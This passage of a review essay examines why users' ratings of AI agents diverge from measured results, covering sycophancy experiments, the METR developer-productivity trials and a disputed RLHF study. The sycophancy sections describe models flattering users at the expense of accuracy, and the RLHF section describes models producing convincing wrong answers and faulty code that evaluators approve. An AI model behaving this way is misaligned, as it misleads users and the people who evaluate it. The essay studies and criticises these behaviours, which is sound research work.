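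More recent models have produced similar disagreements. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind a coding agent that people used for their own work. GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks, while users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding groups of tasks. We might expect a four-to-three split if users liked the two models about equally, but even then, GPT-5 had no advantage in the ratings similar to its advantage on the benchmarks. The benchmarks may be at fault, since most give the agent a fully specified task and no user to consult.

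### Ratings and the quality of finished work

Travel plans and literature reviews have no single right answer, so Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, scored them using an AI model with a written scoring guide. They analysed 184 sessions in which people and agents produced a travel plan, a data analysis or a review of related research, and another 42 in which people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis and make a chart.

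None of the six user ratings correlated much with the quality of the finished work. The correlation was 0.14 for users' ratings of the outcome, 0.03 for satisfaction, and between −0.09 and 0 for the other four. Errors by the AI model that scored the work explain only a small part of this, because its scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.74 with those of human scorers. However, the smaller samples leave a wide margin of error, and a traveller may know that a plan suits them for reasons the scoring guide leaves out.

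The ratings did vary with the length of the interaction, which Imai and colleagues measured by the amount of text that the user and the agent wrote. For work of the same quality, longer interactions went with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.24) but, among people making charts, with more confidence in the result (0.41). Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an agent that needs a lot of back-and-forth if one asked about satisfaction and the other about confidence. These are correlations across sessions, so like the correlation in Hanabi, they don't show how the ratings would rank different agents.

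### A negotiator that its opponents like

In all of the studies above, the person and the agent wanted the same result. By contrast, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, studied agents that bargained against people. The two sides had to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. Each could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers built six agents, and about 100 people negotiated with each.

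Three of the agents learned to maximise their own points. The other three learned to maximise a "fair" reward:

reward = own points − 0.75 × difference between the two sides' points

A deal that gives the agent 8 points and the person 4 is worth 8 to a selfish agent, but only 8 − 0.75 × (8 − 4) = 5 to a fair one. The fair agent prefers a deal that gives each side 6 points, which is worth 6 to it.

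People earned an average of 5.73 points against fair agents and 5.16 against selfish ones. They also liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the result. If an agent's assigned goal is to get the most for its owner, its opponent's approval is a poor measure of success.

However, the conflict with the agent's goal was smaller than this suggests. When the two sides reached a deal, selfish agents earned 6.79 points and fair agents earned 6.28. But people walked away from two of the selfish agents in 20% and 24% of negotiations, compared with 5% or 6% for the fair agents. When failed negotiations were included, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly, and the fair agents' average was slightly higher.

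The third selfish agent had trained against an uncompromising partner and so had learned what happens when neither side compromises. People walked away from it only 10% of the time and earned an average of 6.18 points, more than against any other agent. They rated it nearly as highly as the fair agents. The ratings apparently reflected how people fared and were treated, not the goal the researchers had given the agent.

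### Whether a disliked teammate is a worse one

Ratings that disagree with results may still reflect a real weakness in the agent. Siu and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that being a good partner is itself an ability, which they call "teaming intelligence", and that an agent without it may fail in practice however well it scores. People who can't predict an agent can't plan around it, and if they stop trusting it, they may put in less effort or stop using it. The players who disliked Other-Play most were experts, who are often the first to try a new system.

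Low ratings can be deserved. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually play worse with anyone else. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the human partner's cooperativeness at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4, the order the researchers had predicted. The students learned whether each partner was human before rating it, which may have raised the human partner's rating but cannot explain the large gap between the two agents.

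A team's score already includes some of the harm that a confusing agent does. If Other-Play's partners played worse because they could not follow it, their scores were lower, and treating their dislike as further evidence of poor performance would count the same harm twice. A preference adds information about performance only where it reflects something the score leaves out, such as the effort of working with the agent, the results of later games, or whether anyone would choose to use the agent again.

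Voluntary use alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people score 12 without help, 20 with a capable agent that they dislike and 17 with a weaker one that they like. If they always use the agent they like but use the other only half the time, their average with the disliked agent is

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16

The weaker agent then gives better results, 17 against 16, and the ratings correctly predict this. If an employer required everyone to use the agent they had, and disliking it did not affect their work, the stronger agent would score 3 points higher.

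None of these experiments measured whether people kept using the agents they preferred. The 2021 Hanabi players had only three games with each agent, and their scores were still improving. With more practice, they might have learned to read Other-Play's hints and come to like it, or they might have stopped trying.

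## Experiments on agreeable and persuasive models

The Hanabi players gave lower ratings to an agent they found hard to work with. An agent's manner can also raise its ratings, for example when it takes the user's side, speaks warmly, or presents a wrong answer so well that the user believes it. These behaviors tend to occur together in everyday use, since an agent that takes the user's side usually does so in friendly words. Experiments can partly separate them by changing how the same underlying model talks.

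Courtesy is part of user experience, so users aren't wrong to prefer a courteous agent. They make an error when they let an agent's pleasantness affect their ratings of its accuracy or judgement. Showing that this has happened requires an independent standard for a good reply, which several of these experiments lack.

### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that tested how sycophancy affects ratings.

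In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined having written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose four posts whose writers the forum had condemned but GPT-4o had defended. Participants then read a reply that either supported the writer, as GPT-4o had, or restated a forum member's criticisms in GPT-4o's style. The supportive replies came from an ordinary release of GPT-4o that predated the update OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too sycophantic, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

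In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

In both experiments, people rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9% higher. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7. People who chatted with the supportive model also rated it 8% higher on "performance trust" (whether it was capable and dependable, for example) and 9% higher on "moral trust" (whether it was truthful and had integrity). They were 13% more inclined to use it again.

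People who used the supportive model also rated their own behaviour in their conflicts as 25% more right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change. In the imagined quarrels, these figures were 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

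The imagined quarrels are better evidence than the live chats that the ratings were mistaken, because the ratings of replies to them can be checked against the forum's verdict, and people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it. The verdict is an imperfect standard, since the researchers deliberately chose posts on which the forum and GPT-4o disagreed, and some of these may be arguable. The live chats had no such standard. The critical model condemned everyone, so people who had behaved well had good reason to give it a low rating.

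Neither experiment included a neutral reply, so the 9% difference could be a reward for support, a penalty for condemnation, or both. Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

People don't seem to have noticed the flattery, since they described the supportive and critical models as objective or fair about equally often. They probably couldn't have told a researcher how much the model's agreement had swayed them, like the students who denied that liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings.

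In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same kinds of reply, labelled as written by either a person or an AI system. They rated the replies higher for quality and trust when they thought the writer was human, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the replies changed their view of the quarrel. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a user has discounted the advice.

### How much agreement users want

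Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different personas through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The objective persona judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona acknowledged the user's view before gently raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user even when that made its answers less accurate. The experiment also included a baseline model with no extra instructions for comparison.

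All four versions scored 53% or 54% on general-knowledge questions that gave no hint of the user's opinion. In a second test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model and argued for a wrong answer. The objective persona finished with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 45% and the hard-sycophantic persona with 9%.

The researchers then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline.

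The lower scores for respect and satisfaction are not errors. Policy questions like these have no established correct answers, and people may have enjoyed the discussion less. They were less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% for the baseline, and losing confidence may be uncomfortable even when it is good for them.

Trust is a different matter, because the objective persona was the most accurate of the four when users pushed for a wrong answer. Participants had not seen it tested this way, so they seem to have judged its reliability from how the conversation felt, which is the weak halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Their inference was poor, since agreeable personas were no more accurate on neutral questions and much less accurate under pressure. The gap in the paper's title is between accuracy on a benchmark and trust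 formed in a conversation about something else, so the experiment does not show people choosing a less accurate answer over a more accurate one.

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.30 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas. The confidence interval for the objective persona's advantage over the baseline runs from −0.13 to 0.18 points, so its blunter feedback could have raised quality by more than half of the average improvement or lowered it slightly.

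*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also finds that extra flattery brings little benefit once a model is already agreeable. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. For each decision, the researchers randomly gave the person no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the option the person was leaning towards, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that more flattery doesn't always earn a better rating.

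The ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so a model can favour the user's view and still deserve a good rating for usefulness.

People prefer some agreement to none. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice therefore looks like a legitimate taste for conversation they enjoyed.

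These results fit together if ratings rise as a model moves from open disagreement to moderate agreement and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If most current models already agree enough that their ratings have leveled off, agreement may distort comparisons between them less than one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' 9%. An agent would be most at risk of an unfairly low rating if its developer had made it unusually willing to disagree.

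### AI advisers compared with human ones

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

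On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the AI adviser 5.8 for rationality and 5.6 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.5 and 4.4 for the human advisers. They also rated it more sycophantic, at 5.7 against 4.8. The transcripts support the sycophancy ratings, as the AI adviser affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

It is tempting to conclude that agreement earned the AI adviser its high ratings, but it can explain only a small part of them. Among people with a human adviser, perceived sycophancy had a correlation of 0.38 with trustworthiness. Among those with the AI adviser, the correlation was 0.22. The two kinds of adviser differed by 0.63 standard deviations in perceived sycophancy, so even if the larger correlation were entirely due to cause and effect, agreement would produce a difference in trust of about

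0.38 × 0.63 = 0.24 standard deviations

The actual difference was 0.92. Much of the rest of the difference may have been deserved, because the AI adviser wrote 525 words per conversation on average, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. Some of that remainder may also reflect a general belief that machines are logical, because the rationality questions were about what participants had expected of the human's or the algorithm's judgement.

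The term "sycophancy" is slightly misleading here. Participants rated whether the advice matched their first opinion and reassured them about their plan, and honest advice would also do both if the plan was sensible.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. AI advice may still have had an effect, because the results are compatible with its having reduced donations by about £10. The donations also don't show that the high ratings were wrong, because the advisers' job was to help people decide and there is no correct amount to give. The experiment shows that people can rate two advisers very differently without a detectable difference in what they do.

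### Warmth without agreement

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. In the first experiment, half of the supportive replies and half of the critical ones sounded like a close friend, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, performance trust, or willingness to use the model again. Supportive replies raised all three, so warm wording alone does not explain why participants preferred them.

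Moral trust was the exception. If the published regression uses the usual coding, agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply's tone was neutral and by almost nothing when it was warm. A friendly critic may already seem well-meaning, so agreement would add less. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so this result needs replication. If it holds, developers could use a warmer tone to recover some of the trust that an honest agent loses by disagreeing. Naveed and Fain's objective persona may have done worse because of its tone as well as its disagreement, and they acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these effects.

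People can also like a warm agent more without relying on it more. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In another, people considered moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective than humans.

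In the most realistic experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The university's account does not report sample sizes or how often the agents were right. People should follow good advice and reject bad advice, so lower compliance could be good or bad depending on how often the agents were right. The experiments are still a reason not to use likeability ratings to predict whether people will follow an agent's advice.

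Training may make agents both warmer and more effective. *CollabBench* (2026) trained agents to play cooperative games with partners of different personalities, including an anxious partner who needed reassurance. The training rewarded both progress in the game and responses that suited the partner. The trained agents were 19.5% more efficient than the original models and scored 24.4% higher on measures of helpfulness, trust and empathy. However, language models played the partners in these tests, and the agents had been trained for much the same qualities that the tests measured. Because efficiency and warmth improved together, it is also unclear how much warmth alone would add to a rating.

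### Convincing wrong answers

An agent can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. This concern is usually about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training can reward the model for being persuasive instead of correct.

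In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Before and after the training, people judged whether the model's work was correct. They had three minutes and access to the story for each reading question, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct judgements.

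The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often:

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, votes from Arena users | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
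| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

These results clearly show errors by the evaluators, because both tasks have correct answers and the evaluators were trying to find them. In the first reading condition, they ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

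The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often.

Differences of this size could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose that users accept 90% of any agent's right answers. Agent A is right 60% of the time, and users accept 41% of its wrong answers. Agent B is right only 50% of the time, but users accept 65% of its wrong answers. Their approval rates are

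A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 70%

B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 78%

Agent B would get as much approval as A even if it were right only 22% of the time.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF produces such agents. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the model had trained on stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so training could teach the first model to give convincing answers but not correct ones. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

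Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the reward based on Arena votes. This time they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the second model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main problem. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the model in the other two conditions.

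*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's group. The group argues that many developers also truncate long texts, and says it hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Some human feedback is like that, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice, and a reward model that usually can't see the information it needs is a poor example of standard practice. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

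The critique weakens the finding about ratings much less. Whatever made the models persuasive, the evaluators had the full story or a program they could run, and they still accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another of about equal accuracy. But they were judging someone else's task under time pressure. A programmer who kept using the faulty code would probably discover some of its errors and might then rate the agent lower and more accurately.

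## Users' estimates checked against clocks and session records

People who use an agent for weeks on their own work have more evidence for judging it than Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and researchers can check one of their beliefs, how much time the agent saves, quite directly. An estimate of time saved covers only part of an agent's quality, but it has a correct answer, unlike a rating of how "helpful" or "intelligent" the agent is.

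A clock measures how long a task took with the agent, but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

### A coin flip for each task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dealt with this problem by assigning the use of AI at random. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, were work the developers wanted to do anyway and took about two hours each.

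Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They most often used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

A coin flip decided which tasks the developers did with AI, so both groups have the same mix of tasks, apart from chance. The tasks done without AI therefore show roughly how long the others would have taken without it. If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for tedious or unfamiliar tasks, and any difference in average times could have come from the tasks. The developers also had to list their tasks before the flip. Otherwise they might have split jobs into smaller pieces when using AI, which would have made each piece look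 quick.

By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and their average time was 34% longer. The researchers adjusted for this with the model

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The forecasts are a fair measure of difficulty because the developers made them before the coin flip, so the result of the flip could not have influenced them. After this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

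The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. By that estimate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, but it actually took about 119. The error in the estimates is more certain than the slowdown, which is only just distinguishable from no effect. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, the developers were wrong by 22 percentage points.

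The developers kept track of how long they worked, since the measured times came mostly from their own logs. For tasks with screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs showed 24%. The developers could also tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They went wrong in comparing their times with and without AI. Each did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and never did the same task both ways. A 19% difference is hard to notice when tasks vary from minutes to hours.

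Developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference, and Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Someone who prefers easier work can reasonably rate a slower tool highly, so a favourable overall rating can be right even when the estimate of time saved is wrong.

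Some developers used AI more than was productive because they knew they were in a study of it. This overuse may have increased the slowdown, but it does not explain why they thought they had been faster.

### An estimate that was too low

An earlier trial suggests that users can also underestimate how much an agent helps. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports on 95 freelance programmers hired to write a simple web server. Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool, and 50 to work without it. In each group, 35 finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Copilot's users estimated that it had increased their productivity by 35%.

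The evidence for an underestimate is weaker than the evidence for the overestimate METR found. The confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the 35% estimate could have been about right. That estimate was also of the rise in productivity, which is slightly different from time saved. Taken literally, a 35% rise in productivity means doing the same work in 1/1.35 = 74% of the time, a saving of 26%, which is further below the measured saving but still within the interval.

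The researchers showed the programmers who had worked without Copilot a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much the tool would have helped them. Their average answer was also 35%. Copilot's users may therefore have reported what programmers generally expected of such a tool, rather than what they had learned from using it. Using Copilot did raise the highest monthly price at which programmers said they would want to hear about its release, which averaged $27.25 among users and $16.91 among the others.

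Across the two trials, users' estimates differed by about 15 percentage points, while the measured effects differed by about 75. In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) attributes the difference in measured effects to the tasks. A web server is a small, self-contained job, whereas METR's developers worked in large projects where they had years of experience. If users give similar estimates in such different conditions, their estimates are a poor guide to where an agent helps.

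Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. The measured times gave this some support, since each increase of 10 percentage points in scribe use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. But the study found no overall association between the savings physicians perceived and the changes in their measured times. The physicians could therefore be right as a group that the scribe saved time, even though their individual answers did not show who had benefited. Only about 34 physicians reported no saving, which limits the comparison between them and the rest.

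### Tasks that developers withheld

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

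The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Others found it hard to log their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

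Suppose that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. Over all ten tasks, it would save

(3 × 1.2 + 7 × 0.1) / 20 = 21.5% of the time

If the developer submits only the seven tasks that gain least, the trial will show a saving of 5%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for those seven tasks, but the trial doesn't measure the saving on the other three. A developer who correctly reports saving about a fifth of their working time across all ten tasks will therefore seem to have exaggerated fourfold.

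Withholding tasks makes sense only if developers have some idea of where AI helps most, and a reanalysis of the trial's data offers weak evidence that they do. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast, and gave no margin of error. The difference may also reflect task length, since AI can save an hour only on fairly long tasks.

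The slowdown that METR measured in 2025 does not describe current tools. By February 2026, METR thought that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and found that both coding assistants and agents increased coding productivity. Firms' output rose by less. With agents, this was because colleagues needed more time to review the code. A developer can therefore be right that they have become faster even if their company releases little more software.

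Models have also improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI model and the same task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back the tasks that suited it best. The design suits someone choosing between two agents, though it does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

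The lasting finding of the 2025 trial is that users' own estimates can be wrong by tens of percentage points, even about work they know well, and a better agent doesn't show them how long the task would have taken without it. It is less clear whether users of current agents tend to overestimate. The trial had only 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that collected survey answers and field results from the same people on the same measure.

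### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. For three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

These answers can all be honest. METR (2026) explains why with the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a code change, and the engineer uses the spare time to write more of them, finishing four documents and eight code changes a day. Without AI, that would have taken 12 hours, so the gain in speed on the new work is

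12 / 8 = 1.5 times

But the old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.33 times (8 / 6). If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × code changes, that value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

The three figures differ more when AI makes some tasks much faster. A researcher might use an agent to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week. Without the agent, the researcher would never have built it, because it wasn't worth a week of work. An evaluator who asks how much faster people work will therefore tend to get a larger number than one who asks how much more people achieve.

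Differences between tasks do not explain all the variation in the answers. METR intended two of its value questions to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other asked about fractions of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

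METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they answered more accurately because they knew about the 2025 trial. But knowing about the trial may instead have led them to underestimate their gains, just as a description of an AI model can lower people's opinion of it. Their work may also gain less from AI. Choosing between these explanations would require a separate measurement of their work. The survey's averages may not be typical of technical workers, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

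### Records without a coin flip

Analysing logs of what people and agents did is much cheaper than running randomised trials. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time was between 1.5 and 13 times the actual time, depending on the person, and METR treats this ratio as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The logs replace users' memories of how long they spent, but the time without AI is still a guess, made by a model instead of the user.

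Other studies compare users' answers with counts of activity. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) reports that Stray and colleagues examined 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a public-sector organisation in Norway. Developers there felt more productive with AI, but measures such as the number of code updates and lines added did not rise significantly. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), by contrast, survey answers and logs were consistent. Of the developers surveyed, 82.3% said AI had increased their productivity, and the number of characters that AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for other developers.

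Neither result is a strong test of the users' answers. A developer who solves a problem with less code has become more productive, even though the line count falls. A developer may also type more only because there is more to rewrite. Developers chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been increasing their output for other reasons.

In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of the engineers surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Both figures are self-reported, so we can't tell whether the engineers were right about the time. Even so, many were evidently satisfied for reasons other than a large time saving, so a company that wants to know about time saved should at least ask about it directly.

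### The effort behind a good result

Two users can get equally good results from an agent with very different amounts of work. Imai and colleagues therefore define the productivity of a session as

productivity = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost)

Here *z* means the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that kind of task. Quality is the score that an AI model gave the finished work. Cost is a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process:

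cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

The agent's text counts half because people usually read faster than they write. If a travel plan is one standard deviation better than average and its cost is half a standard deviation below average, its productivity is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. An equally good plan whose cost is two standard deviations above average has a productivity of 1 − 2 = −1. The formula resembles the one in PARADISE, but it gives quality and cost equal weight instead of deriving the weights from users' satisfaction.

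Among travel-planning sessions with the best quality scores, token counts ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. These are the extremes, and plans with the same mark on a five-point scale are not necessarily equally good or equally hard to produce. A weekend in one city takes less discussion than a family tour of several. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the finished plans would miss a large difference in how people arrived at them.

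Users' ratings did not consistently reflect this cost, since satisfaction fell in longer sessions while confidence rose. For charts of the same quality, usefulness ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with cost. With only 42 participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, which is too wide a range to tell whether usefulness ratings were related to cost.

Imai and colleagues conclude that ratings are not a reliable substitute for measuring productivity. That follows only if tokens are a good measure of effort, which is doubtful. One user may read every line of a long answer while another looks only for the name of the hotel, and the formula assigns both the same effort. It leaves out an hour spent checking flights on another website. Some of the text it counts as effort may also be exactly what the user wanted to read.

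The researchers also tried other measures of effort, such as the number of turns in the conversation and the user's tokens alone. The resulting productivity rankings had correlations of at least 0.70 with one another in the travel, data-analysis and literature-review tasks, and at least 0.91 in the chart-making task. Some of this agreement arises because every version of the productivity formula includes the same quality scores. Two versions would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their measures of effort were unrelated to each other and to quality. All of the alternatives also count text or turns, so comparing them doesn't show whether such counts reflect effort.

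A longer conversation is not always a waste. Higher cost went with better work in literature reviews (a correlation of 0.55) and with worse work in chart-making (−0.48). Subtracting cost from a literature review's score may penalise the discussion that made the review good. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and advise interpreting productivity within one kind of task.

The transcripts also show how often users had to correct a misunderstanding, which is a more direct sign of wasted effort. Users did this 0.83 times per session in the least productive quarter of sessions, compared with 0.22 in the most productive quarter. Part of that difference arises because the formula tends to rate short sessions as more productive, and short sessions leave less room for corrections. But users also made corrections about twice as often per turn in the least productive sessions. Counting corrections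 may therefore detect a burdensome agent better than counting words, although the study did not compare either count with a direct measure of users' workload.

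## Ratings collected from deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment can collect a rating from every participant and assign the tasks, but most users of a released product ignore the request for a rating, and they all bring their own tasks. The company may also train the next version of its agent on the ratings, which pushes the agent toward whatever behavior users approve of.

### Who answers

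In the study of coding agents by Chen and colleagues, users rated only about 5% of sessions. This low response rate biases the average rating if the decision to answer depends on how the work went, but not if the people who answer are typical.

Suppose that agent A satisfies 80% of its users and agent B satisfies 70%, and that 5% of satisfied users rate either agent. A's unhappy users stay to complain, so 10% of them leave a rating. B's unhappy users mostly give up and close the window, so only 2% of them do. For every 1,000 users, the agents receive

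A: 800 × 0.05 = 40 good ratings and 200 × 0.10 = 20 bad ones (67% good)

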